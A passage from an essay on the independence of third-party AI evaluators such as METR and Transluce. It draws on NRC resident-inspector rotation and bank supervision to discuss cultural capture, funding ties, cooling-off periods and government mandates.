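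Residents told GAO that they needed one to two years to get to know a plant. They would therefore work below their full potential for a third to two-thirds of a three-year tour, compared with 20% to 40% of a five-year tour and 14% to 29% of a seven-year one. Rotation also removes the inspector who remembers earlier faults and can see a pattern in them. Unless that inspector left very good notes, the next one will see each fault as isolated.

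Forced moves can drive experienced people out. When the NRC began reassigning regional inspectors to plants, the share of reactor inspectors lost each year rose from 3.5% to 17%. Inspectors can also resign or be promoted well before they reach any time limit. In November 1997, resident inspectors had been at their current plants for an average of 1.36 years, down from 1.79 in 1994. Callan attributes the fall to high attrition and promotions. Many residents were still learning about their plants as a result.

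An agency can reduce the knowledge lost to rotation by staggering its inspectors' terms. Suppose two inspectors share a plant, each serves for five years, and one arrives two and a half years after the other. Even if each takes two years to learn the plant, one of them will always know it well. The experienced inspector can teach the newcomer, who can point out problems, such as rust, that everyone else has stopped noticing.

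Rotating evaluators may lose less knowledge at an AI developer, because much of what they learn about a particular model goes out of date within months anyway. What they learn about the company, such as whom to ask about a test and what staff mean by "negligible", stays useful for longer. If that takes six months to learn, evaluators who move every year will spend half their time learning it.

GAO preferred measures that leave the inspector in place and change who checks the inspector's work. Some NRC offices gave residents a new supervisor every three years, or sent supervisors to the plants monthly instead of quarterly. Others sent residents to a different plant for about two weeks. One resident explained that inspectors have to judge whether a plant is clean enough, and that seeing other plants helps them do so. Evaluators face the same difficulty when a developer calls its monitoring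 thorough, and METR can compare what Anthropic and OpenAI each mean by that. Such comparisons counteract cultural capture and add to what an evaluator knows, but they also increase the risk of carrying one company's secrets to another.

In its guidance on objectivity, the NRC told supervisors to look for patterns in inspectors' behavior. An inspector may be losing objectivity if they keep accepting the operator's word without checking, use defensive language about the operator, or become hostile to it. These signs are useful, and someone could look for them in an evaluator's reports and messages. But the NRC also counted general agreement with regional managers about an event's significance as a sign of objectivity. An inspector who had raised the alarm at Davis-Besse might have scored badly on that measure.

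A long cooling-off period may be hard to impose on AI evaluators, because few people have the necessary skills and many of them expect to work for a developer. A ban on discussing jobs with a company during an evaluation would be much easier to accept, and the evaluation would lose almost no knowledge. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard does not cover pending job offers, recent employment or past consulting work. In Bak-Coleman's invented example, a company offers an evaluator four times his salary, plus equity, while he is still assessing it. The evaluator also worries that he won't be invited back if his report is critical. A ban on job discussions would prevent the offer but would not remove this worry.

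Peer review is difficult when the reviewers can't see the evidence. METR could say which of Anthropic's redactions mattered, but that doesn't let another team check the analysis. A second organisation with the same access could check it. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, considers repeatable tests important as well as access. Such tests would help because another team could run them without having to learn anything from the developer's staff.

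### Whether METR can check Anthropic

In September 2026 Gyges rejected Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to remove. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if the independence rules for accountants applied to it.

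Gyges also objects to METR's funding. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which is very valuable. It also received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, had funded. Coefficient Giving's main donors have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works there and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

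The objection about size is hard to dispute. METR's team at Anthropic has six people, while the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 for each of the largest banks. Six people can examine a few important questions carefully, but they can't monitor a company with thousands of employees. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR similarly said it had not intended to claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability". It has gained much more access since then, without a similar increase in its powers.

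METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. It criticised Anthropic's survey of 16 staff, and in November it revealed that the public version of a risk report had obscured how finely balanced one judgement was. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would have done neither. But METR agreed each time that the risk was low or very low. It may well have been right, but a culturally captured evaluator could also criticise a company's reasoning and still accept its conclusions. Readers can't easily tell whether an evaluator is captured or just agrees with the company, particularly when they can't see most of the evidence.

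Other evaluators have similar ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some of them for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that has supported much AI safety research. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of its 2025 revenue, and donations from OpenAI employees 6%. Transluce took no money from the companies themselves, and the donations were unrestricted. It deserves credit for publishing the figures, but an organisation that gets more than a third of its revenue from these donors has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with them.

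Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess, but this doesn't solve the problem of who pays them. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. With a pooled fund, every developer would pay a fee and someone other than the developers would choose the evaluators. The NRC already gets most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, and they can't withhold those fees if they dislike an inspection.

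Gyges's objection about authority is the most serious. Anthropic invited METR in and could end the arrangement, and METR's staff know this. Leicht, writing shortly before Gyges, also thought capture is a bigger problem while developers can choose whether to have evaluators. He thinks that under a government mandate, evaluators could become more adversarial because their access would no longer depend on the company's goodwill, and they could manage with less familiarity with its staff as their official authority grew.

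A mandate would largely remove evaluators' fear of not being invited back, provided that the developer could not replace them with friendlier ones. But Leicht accepts that it would not remove social ties, and the older cases support this. The residents at Davis-Besse and the examiners at the New York Fed had legal backing and still trusted the companies too much. Evaluators who keep their distance from staff would also learn less of what they went inside to learn, since staff tell fewer stories at lunch to someone they regard as an adversary.

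Regulators could reduce the social pressure by giving evaluators extensive access without a permanent desk. Bennett argues that it makes sense for supervisors to live near a nuclear plant, where the important processes are physical, but that they can do almost everything in finance remotely. British bank regulators tend not to station staff permanently in banks. He expects AI to be more like finance, except when supervisors need to examine a model's internals, which they should probably do at the developer's offices for security. Evaluators who visited only for interviews, or when something looked wrong, would overhear less, but they would be less likely to become friends with the people they assess.

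Developers and their on-site evaluators can adopt some of the NRC's rules without waiting for a law. The NRC discourages its resident inspectors from joining social activities with plant employees and requires them to disclose any existing relationships. METR could also move out of Constellation. Its team already has desks at Anthropic, so it would lose little knowledge by doing its other work in a building without AI company staff.
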